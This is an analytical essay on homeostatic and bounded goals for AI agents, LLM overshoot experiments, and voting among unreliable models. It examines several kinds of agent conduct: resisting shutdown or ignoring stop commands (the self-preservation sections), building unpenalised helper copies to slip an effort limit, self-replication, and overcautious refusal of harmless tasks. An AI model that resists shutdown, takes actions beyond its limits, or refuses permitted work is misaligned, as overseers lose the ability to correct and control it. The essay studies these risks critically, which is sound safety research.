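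Both models largely succeeded with one variable, but with two they often began well and then drove one variable far past its target. In the most extreme published trial, GPT-4o mini had both variables within 5 units of their targets at step 8. From step 31 it consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units of the second resource, and by step 99 it was consuming 325. The second variable finished 10,978 units above its target, while the first finished 3 above. Even if every later random change had been −7, the second variable would have taken more than 1,500 steps to return to its target.

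Other overshoots were smaller. In one trial, GPT-4o mini managed both variables for about 40 steps but finished 227 units too high on one of them. In another, it had almost stopped consuming the second resource, and its excess had fallen from 48 units to 31. It then began taking 5 units at a time and finished 131 too high. The model had been responding correctly before it overshot, so it probably did not simply misunderstand the task.

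The third task let the model harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals, with diminishing returns on each. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial by giving 3 units to the first goal and 7 to the second. From step 11 until the end, it gave all 10 to the first goal, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Results improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence to the prompt saying that balance was beneficial. Even then, in one trial, GPT-4o mini went from an even split to giving all 10 units to the second goal within six steps, and it kept doing so.

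In the fourth task, food regrew faster when the model left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much for the stock to recover well, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach a ceiling of 20 and then cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4. The stock returned to 20 even after a harvest of 4, so a steady 4 would have yielded more food with less variation.

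Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, an agent that pushes one measure up without limit. The comparison describes the behaviour better than it explains it, because GPT-4o mini was losing reward as it overshot. It received those rewards as text at every step, so a program that was maximising its reward would have stopped. They also suggest that a model may continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. This seems more plausible for the worst trial, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is the kind of sequence that a language model continues well. Pattern continuation doesn't explain why the models coped with one variable, and the abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* leaves that question open. Asking the models to optimise for the best rewards might encourage excess, but the prompt for one variable had the same wording.

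The models didn't need a record of their earlier actions to do these tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose included it mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use long inputs. A simple experiment would be to delete the record and show the model only the current values. If the overshoots disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause, and engineers would have an easy fix.

The published results don't show how often the models failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose annotated the failures by hand and gave no overall rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend this choice by arguing that the failures start at different steps and affect different variables, so averaging the trials would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but it doesn't apply to a count of trials that finished more than 50 units from a target, which anyone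 could make from the public raw logs.

Both models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than those in use by late 2026, but the published BioBlue results still cover only these two. The results are evidence that describing a bounded goal in a prompt may not bound a model's behaviour, but they can't show how common the problem is today.

### Learning a right amount by trial and error

The BioBlue models had no special training on bounded goals, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a designer builds such goals into the reward. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Its agents move around a 5 by 5 grid looking for food and, in some versions, water, gold and silver. Where food has a right amount, an agent loses points for both hunger and overeating.

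He tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each in three configurations. He ran 100 trials of each configuration, with about a million training steps per trial, and then tested the trained agents on new layouts of the grid. For comparison, he also ran an agent that acted at random, one that followed handwritten rules, and GPT-4o mini. The language model had only one trial per environment because of the budget. The table gives average scores.

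| Environment | Random | Best learner | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a right amount | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each with a right amount | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Two agents sharing one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best learners matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better, but did no better than an agent acting at random when there was a right amount of food. Practising on the same layout as the test helped somewhat, but the best learner still scored only −72.91. These scores combine the penalties for too little and too much food, so we can't tell from them whether an agent starved or overate. They do show that a learner may not discover how to earn a reward even when the reward has the right shape.

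The handwritten rules show that the tasks were solvable, but in an environment where food regrew, they scored 0.64 and the random agent scored 9.04. The random agent did better because it took so long to find the food that the food had spread across the map. Averages can also hide occasional failures. Pihlakas reports experiments in which one algorithm did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

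If an engineer knows which quantity to hold steady and which action changes it, an ordinary feedback loop would work better than any of these learners. Bounded goals are more interesting for agents whose work is too varied for a fixed rule. One commenter on Pihlakas's post suggested training language models on five very different tasks at once, so that they had to divide their time. That would test Pihlakas's proposal more directly than BioBlue does.

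### Bounded goals and unlimited precautions

A bounded goal limits how much of something an agent should produce, but it doesn't limit how certain the agent should be of having produced it. If x is the number of paperclips and T is the target, the expected squared penalty is

E[(T − x)²] = (T − E[x])² + Var(x)

An agent that makes T paperclips on average reduces the first term to zero. It can still reduce the second, the variance, by recounting the paperclips, guarding them or stockpiling wire in case some go missing. Later precautions may reduce the variance very little, but if the agent loses nothing by taking them, it does best to continue. Replacing the set point with a range makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because there is nearly always some chance that the number of paperclips will fall outside the range.

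Pihlakas accepts that goals like accumulating money or guarding against future risks may have no natural limit. He would apply diminishing returns to them and to safety checks, since an agent might otherwise use all the resources in the universe confirming that it is safe. Diminishing returns aren't enough by themselves, because the logarithm in the first table keeps rising as the agent uses more. Something else has to make the next precaution not worth taking. When the agent has several goals, that is the time and material the precaution would take away from the others.

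An agent that is penalized for effort could avoid most of the penalty by delegating the work. A commenter on Pihlakas's post imagined an agent whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for all effort. The agent wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, because the penalty would outweigh the slight gain in certainty. But it could rent a server and run a copy of its own program with the penalty deleted, and the copy would build the fortress. The commenter argued that giving the agent more goals wouldn't help, because it could pursue them while the copy did the building.

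Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis is one necessary property of a safe agent and was never meant to be sufficient. He argued that building a helper would have consequences for the main agent, which would be accountable for whatever the helper did. He also argued that a properly constructed helper would follow diminishing returns and respect the main agent's other goals. In these last two replies, he assumes much of what he needs to show. Accountability restrains an agent only if being held to account matters to its goals, and the objection is that the agent may gain by building a helper that is not properly constructed.

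His better answer was that someone who orders 100 paperclips normally intends to take them away, so the bin needn't hold 100 forever. If the task ends on delivery, the agent has nothing left to guard. This works for errands, but an agent that has to hold a quantity steady for as long as it runs still has an incentive to take precautions. Another commenter supported the design for agents of roughly human ability that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves, but the objection is serious because of agents that exceed those limits.

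### Satisficers and maximisers

Stuart Armstrong had raised a similar problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result reaches some threshold, while a maximiser always takes the plan with the highest expected result. A maximiser therefore does at least as well as a satisficer by the same measure, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. Armstrong concluded that if a satisficer can rewrite its own program, an easy way for it to reach its threshold is to become a maximiser, which then does the planning.

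A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can get 10 by refusing them. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected result is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, so her expected result would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

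As other readers rightly objected, a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to change, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for such cases. It is still dangerous, because it accepts any plan that reaches the threshold. If building a maximiser is one of those plans, the rule gives no reason to choose a harmless one instead.

Pihlakas's two-sided goals avoid part of this problem. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed a goal that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal would score 0 if it built a helper that made as many paperclips as possible, because the helper would push the expected number out of that range. But an agent with a squared penalty would still have a reason to build a helper that only protected the right number of paperclips, because that would reduce the variance.

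A goal that depends only on the expected number of paperclips removes that attraction too. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies such agents, whose goal in the simplest case is to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. But making 100 paperclips and tossing a coin for 0 or 200 satisfy such a goal equally well, whereas the expected squared penalty is 0 for the first and 10,000 for the second. Giving the agent a reason to avoid wild gambles also gives it some reason to take precautions, which the designer then has to limit by other means.

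Requiring the agent to keep its expectations on target in the future creates another loophole. Armstrong pointed out that once the agent reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because its expectation would never fall without new information. In an incubator, this would be like disconnecting the thermometer while it showed the right temperature.

Armstrong and his commenters also disagreed about whether having many goals would help. One commenter noted that maximising one quantity could ruin the agent's chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that an agent can combine two thresholds into one by tracking min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), where U₁ and U₂ are its scores on the two goals and N₁ and N₂ are the thresholds. A satisficer for that combined measure could still turn into a maximiser of it. The commenter answered that the more things a goal includes, the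 harder it is to neglect the things it leaves out, because many of them are connected. This is plausible for closely related human needs, but it doesn't protect anything that the listed goals don't depend on.

Experiments on helpers are at an early stage. Pihlakas plans a gridworld in which the main agent can create two types of helper subagent, one aligned and one a runaway optimiser, and must learn to create only the aligned type. This would test whether an agent can recognise a bad helper, but it would be a weaker test of how an agent behaves when it recognises one and would gain by creating it anyway.

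*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which evaluates the risk that agents will copy themselves, uses a task closer to ordinary work. The agent runs as a service on a cluster of computers and has to keep its request queue and response time within healthy limits. Starting more copies of itself is one obvious way to do that. A second version of the instructions also restricts how the agent can stay within those limits, by forbidding it to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources.

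## Giving a machine internal needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argued that a machine should have a condition of its own to protect, which its choices can improve or damage. A target such as making 100 paperclips is weaker, because it concerns the machine's work and missing it does the machine no harm.

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. An organism's goals come from having to stay alive, whereas a machine gets its goals from a designer. Man and Damasio would give the machine an overriding goal of self-preservation, so that it could judge its actions by their effects on itself. They doubt that an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders until it can no longer carry out new ones. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) illustrates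 this with a machine that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one.

Man and Damasio expected such machines to work better across a range of environments, the only one of their two predictions that bears on reliability. They also expected the machines to have something equivalent to feelings. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) pursues this second idea with a simulated agent that must meet three competing needs to survive, and argues that the agent has feelings in a deliberately minimal sense.

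A machine can protect itself without internal needs. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low because an engineer wrote a rule. The proposal goes further by making the machine's ability to act depend on the results of its choices. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) call this "vulnerability", meaning that an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. For example, if a low battery also slowed the vacuum cleaner's motors, every delay would make the dock harder to reach.

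### Reward as a fall in drive

The mathematics comes from a theory of how animals learn to meet their needs, homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

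Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m shape the response. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it produces:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

With n = m = 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 6 units short of water and 8 units short of food has a drive of √(36 + 64) = 10.

| Action | Water | Food | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
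| Eat 3 units | 6 short | 5 short | 7.81 | 2.19 |
| Drink 3 units | 3 short | 8 short | 8.54 | 1.46 |
| Eat 20 units | 6 short | 12 over | 13.42 | −3.42 |

Food brings a larger reward when the deficit is larger, and overeating brings a penalty. Thirst also makes food less rewarding, so 3 units of food that would bring a reward of 3 to an animal with enough water bring less to a thirsty one.

Hungrier animals work harder for food, but straight-line distance doesn't capture this. If food is the only need, 3 units give a reward of 3 whether the animal was 8 units short or 4. Keramati and Gutkin correct this by making n larger than m, with both above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit, so the 3 units give a reward of 39 when the animal is 8 short and 15 when it is 4 short.

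An agent that earns rewards for recovering might seem to profit from starving itself first. To see why it doesn't, let γ be the discount factor, which makes a reward worth γ times as much for each step of delay. The total reward is then

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent earns most by keeping its later drives low. Suppose its drive starts at 10 and can either fall straight to zero or rise to 20 first. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 10 and the detour earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Without discounting (γ = 1), both routes earn 10, so the agent has no reason to avoid the detour, even if a drive of 20 would kill it. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep it stable.

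This kind of learner can also act before an error appears, which the feedback loops described earlier can't do. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received alcohol after a signal each day for eight days, and the alcohol lowered their body temperature less and less. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance reduced their total deviation from normal temperature.

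*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later work in which simulated bodies learned to move around as a by-product of having to find food. Researchers have also run the method on a physical robot. However, the equations don't make an agent vulnerable in Man and Damasio's sense, because a bad choice reduces its reward but can leave its ability to learn intact.

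### A network that changes its own learning rate

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) made a neural network's ability to learn depend on its own decisions. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. An engineer normally sets the learning rate, which determines how far each example shifts the network's weights. In this study, the items being classified could raise or lower the learning rate, and the network used its classifications to regulate the rate. A mistake could therefore impair its later learning.

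Man and colleagues tested the homeostatic network on concept shift, a change in the relationship between images and labels. They swapped labels during training, so the right answer for a picture of a 3 might become "7". The network then had to unlearn the old association as well as learn the new one. The researchers compared it with a network that had a fixed learning rate and one whose rate varied at random, over 20 runs. The random version was a useful control because any variation in the rate might have helped by occasionally making it high just after a swap.

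The homeostatic networks adapted better to the swaps, and their advantage was greatest when labels changed most often. They also performed better when the frequency of the swaps changed. Man and colleagues plotted the accuracies but didn't list them, so readers can only estimate the size of the advantage. In the abstract of a version listed for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, *Need is All You Need* claims only that adding vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

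A network in a changing world needs a variable learning rate. If the rate is low, the network is slow to unlearn old labels after a swap, and if it is high, single examples change the network too much when the labels have stayed the same. But an engineer could vary the rate without making the network vulnerable, by monitoring accuracy and raising the rate when accuracy falls. *Need is All You Need* also lacks a comparison with Adam, a standard training method that automatically adjusts the step size for each weight. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its learning rate through its own outputs, but it doesn't show that the benefit came from being vulnerable.

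The experiment is an early demonstration on easy image sets, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Assuming that the result carries over to large language models would be risky, because they are trained very differently.

### Needs that include someone else's

Damasio and others have since argued that needs could make machines considerate as well as robust. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can die and tend towards death unless they act. Such an agent would try to increase its empowerment, or capacity to influence later events. If its future depended on others, it would have a reason to keep them in good condition too.

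Yoshida and Man tested part of this in simulations. One agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner that can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at every step. The run ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row.

When the first agent's drive covered only its own energy, it rarely passed food. Letting it observe the partner's energy made no real difference. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

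D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions and work out the partner's energy from outward signals. Runs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could only observe the partner, about 2,150 when its drive included the partner's drive, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both observation and the combined drive.

This work supports a narrower claim than the one Christov-Moore and colleagues cite it for. The agent helped because its designers wrote the partner's needs into its drive; having needs of its own had not been enough. In a third simulation, both agents could move around and gather food, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Even with this mutual dependence, they learned to help only when each agent's drive included the other's.

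### Architectures with internal sensing

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) combines these ideas into a general design. Interoception means sensing the body's internal state. In a machine, the equivalent signals might be battery charge, motor strain or the system's uncertainty about its predictions. A homeostatic module keeps these signals within limits. An allostatic module forecasts when they might leave those limits and makes the agent more cautious in advance. An enactive module explores to learn how the agent's actions affect the world and the agent's internal state.

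The simplest way to include the first module is to subtract a cost from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

Candia-Rivera suggests that this subtraction may stop success at the task from making up for internal instability, but it can't guarantee that. If λ is 1, a task reward of 100 with an internal penalty of 60 still leaves 40, so the agent gets a higher total reward by damaging itself than by resting. The framework describes the homeostatic limits as hard constraints, which would solve the problem if the software enforced them separately. But its formula for choosing actions is a weighted sum of the three modules, so a large enough reward from the other two can outweigh the first unless the weights change in time.

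One proposed use is an assistant that guides people with dementia through daily tasks. When a person seems confused, it would simplify its instructions, slow down or put off the task. This sounds useful, but the assistant's most important variables are estimates of the user's confusion and engagement. An engineer could build the same assistant without describing them as the machine's internal condition.

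Researchers have tested many of the components separately. Robots already adjust their behaviour to battery level and motor temperature, and some models decline to answer when their uncertainty is high. Candia-Rivera describes the combined architecture as conceptual and not yet fully validated. Its main prediction is that the three modules together will achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Candia-Rivera proposes testing this by comparing each module alone, each pair and the full system on tasks that combine disturbances, changing conditions and a need to explore. Until someone runs that comparison, there is little reason to prefer the full architecture to its parts.

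Candia-Rivera also lists ways it could fail. An agent might improve its internal readings while serving its user badly, or refuse harmless tasks because they seem risky. It might also put its own stability first and stop helping when the work became demanding.

### The reason to resist shutdown

The main objection to internal needs is that a machine built to protect its own condition has a reason to resist being switched off or modified. Machines without such needs can have one too. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains that an agent with almost any goal can usually do more to achieve it while running. A chess program that plans ahead, for example, would have a reason to stay on until the end of the game. A goal of self-preservation, however, gives the machine a permanent reason to stay on, and does so by design rather than as a side effect.

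Set points don't necessarily give an agent a reason to stay on. In the formula for total reward, the weights on future drives add up to 1, so the agent's reward for staying on equals its present drive minus a weighted average of its future drives. If shutdown simply ends the rewards, an agent with a drive of 10 that expects an average of 4 gains 6 by staying on, but an agent with a drive of 0 that expects the same average loses 4 and would do better switched off. A designer who wants the second agent to survive has to change its rewards, most simply by adding a large penalty for ceasing to operate. That penalty gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown even when it is in good condition.

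One reply is that designers choose which variables the machine protects, so they can make accepting interruption one of them. Chin points to earlier theoretical work on agents whose objectives make them indifferent to interruption. Engineers can also save a machine's state and restart it later, which they can't do with an organism, so the machine needn't treat shutdown as death. This doesn't settle what happens when people want to change the machine's set points, which raises the same difficulty as changing a paperclip target.

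Adding obedience as one more need does not ensure that an agent will stop when told to. Suppose an agent is 8 units short of energy, and ignoring a stop command creates an obedience deficit of 5. If it ignores the command and recharges fully, its drive falls from 8 to 5 and it receives a reward of 3, whereas stopping earns nothing. If it had been only 4 units short, ignoring the command would have raised its drive to 5, for a reward of -1. The same agent could therefore pass a shutdown test when well charged and fail it when depleted. Giving the stop command absolute priority would remove this trade-off from the reward formula, but designers would still have to show that the trained agent follows the formula and doesn't block the command from reaching it.

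Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share priorities with people. The first reply compares two dangers without reducing either. The second is possible, but people share most of their needs and still fight over scarce resources. Their definitions also make the problem harder. An agent has zero empowerment in a state from which it can never act again, so one that seeks empowerment would avoid permanent shutdown unless its designers made an exception.

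None of the experiments with internal needs described here gave an agent the chance to resist shutdown. Yoshida and Man's agents could move, eat and share food, and the digit classifiers could only classify and adjust their learning. Researchers could add a stop signal and an action that disables it to the food-sharing simulation, then record how often agents use that action as their energy falls.

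## Combining unreliable parts: copies, diversity and voting

Cells misfire and die all the time, yet the body usually keeps working. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann asked how a network can give reliable answers when any of its components may fail. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who worked on the same problem, recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann also used to ask why he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey, which were enough to change the thresholds at which his neurons fired.

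Individual neurons can fail at random, but a substance such as whiskey affects all of them at once. Von Neumann's mathematics deals with the random failures. Engineers who combine several AI models also have to worry about failures that affect all the models at once.

### Taking a majority vote

Von Neumann's basic component, the majority organ, has three inputs and passes on whatever signal at least two of them carry. To protect a network, he ran three copies of it on the same data and sent their outputs to a majority organ. If each copy errs independently with probability η, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

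3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

Three copies that each err 10% of the time therefore give a wrong majority 0.030 − 0.002 = 2.8% of the time.

The majority organ can fail too. If it reverses its output with probability ε, the error after the vote is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1%, one vote cuts a 10% error rate to 3.7%, and further rounds bring it down to just over 1%. With ε at 20%, one vote raises the same 10% to 22%, a second raises it to 27%, and further rounds push it towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The error rate climbs towards 50% in this way whenever ε is above 1/6.

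That threshold assumes the most favourable wiring. Von Neumann's proof for networks in general needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of components for each extra step in the computation, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000 components. He called this impractical and turned to a method that carries each signal on a bundle of many lines. After each operation, majority organs vote on groups of three lines. If 20% of the lines are wrong, one round of voting leaves about 10% wrong and a second leaves about 3%. The lines have to be shuffled between rounds because lines that branch from the same component share its errors.

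McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. AI engineers have an easier time because ordinary software counts their votes, so the error rate of the counting step, ε, is practically zero. Voting then reduces any error rate below 50%, provided the errors are independent, which is difficult for AI engineers to achieve.

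### Causes that the parts share

Suppose each part still errs 10% of the time, but 2% of the time a shared cause makes every part err together. In the other 98% of cases, each part errs independently with a probability of about 8.2%.

| Number of parts | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
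| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |

Adding copies cannot bring the error below 2%. The shared cause accounts for a fifth of a single part's errors, so an engineer who measured only a single part could easily dismiss it. When nine parts vote, it accounts for nearly all the errors.

Copying works well against wear, because two pumps of the same design seldom wear out in the same hour. Software doesn't wear out, and two copies of a program with the same bug will fail on the same input every time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of spare hardware doesn't show that spare programs will help against design mistakes.

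Organisms often rely instead on degeneracy, in which different structures do the same job. Edelman and Gally (2001) argue in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that it is found throughout biology, from the genetic code to whole populations. For example, antibodies of different shapes can bind to different sites on the same virus, so the immune system can still recognize the virus after a mutation hides one site. If using three different designs made the 2 percentage points of shared error in the table independent, their majority-vote error would fall from 3.9% back to 2.8%, and adding more designs would keep reducing it.

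Parts with different structures can still fail together when they all receive the same false reading or ambiguous instruction. They may also fail on the same hard problems.

### Programs by different authors

N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other, and the system takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

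Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

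Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The two researchers had written that the method might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that their result might not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in the most critical systems, where failures have to be extremely rare.

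Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, use two older mathematical models that explain the pattern. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

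Suppose programs fail 10% of the time on average. If every input is equally hard, two of them fail together 1% of the time. If they fail half the time on a fifth of the inputs and never on the rest, they fail together 5% of the time, even though nobody copied anyone. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs from two different development processes, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

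If the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two failed independently. This is the mathematical argument for degeneracy, and it depends on different inputs being hard for each process, not on their programs looking different.

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against 115 expected. Most of these failures occurred because many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using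 different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one very bad program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound programs will always outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs made the circle mistake.

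*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader set of 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

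### Different models with the same wrong answers

Similar overlaps appear when models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company overlapped more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve.

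*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of that gap probably arose because weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

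In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. Any system that picks one of their answers, by voting or otherwise, can therefore score at most 94.8% on that set. Researchers usually report how strongly pairs of models' errors correlate, but Chen proves that this limit can't be determined from pairwise correlations.

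An example with three models and four questions shows why. Suppose a different pair of models fails on each of the first three questions, and none fails on the fourth. Each model gets two questions wrong, each pair fails together once, and at least one model is right on every question. Now suppose each model fails alone on one of the first three questions, and all three fail on the fourth. The individual scores and the overlaps are the same as before, but no method of choosing among the models' answers can get the fourth question right. A majority vote still does better in the second arrangement, with three right answers instead of one.

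A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them barely changed the result. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, so averaging them cancelled the scatter. But different models' averages were off in the same direction on the same questions, so asking more models didn't cancel the shared error. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions.

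Engineers can do better by choosing models that fail on different questions. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated samples from one model when the two were of similar quality. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, the errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate, and judges with more independent errors didn't always produce a more accurate vote. A backup model from another provider may keep a service running through an outage but repeat the main model's mistakes.

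### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that voting can correct errors throughout a very long task when those errors are close to independent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs on 1% of moves would be expected to make its first error after about a hundred moves.

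Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions. Only that move and those positions carried over to the next prompt, so old text couldn't accumulate and interfere with later answers. At each step, software kept sampling answers until one had k more votes than any other.

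The chance of success follows from a short argument. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winning sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This factor is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it gives the odds that the right answer wins:

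P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every step does:

P(task right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For a model that is right on 99% of steps, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and a million steps give these results.

| Lead required, k | Chance of error per step | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
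| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from k = 3 to k = 4 votes takes a third more votes and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. Each additional vote in the required lead allows a task 99 times as long at the same risk of failure. Meyerson and colleagues' model erred less than 1% of the time, so k = 3 was enough, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

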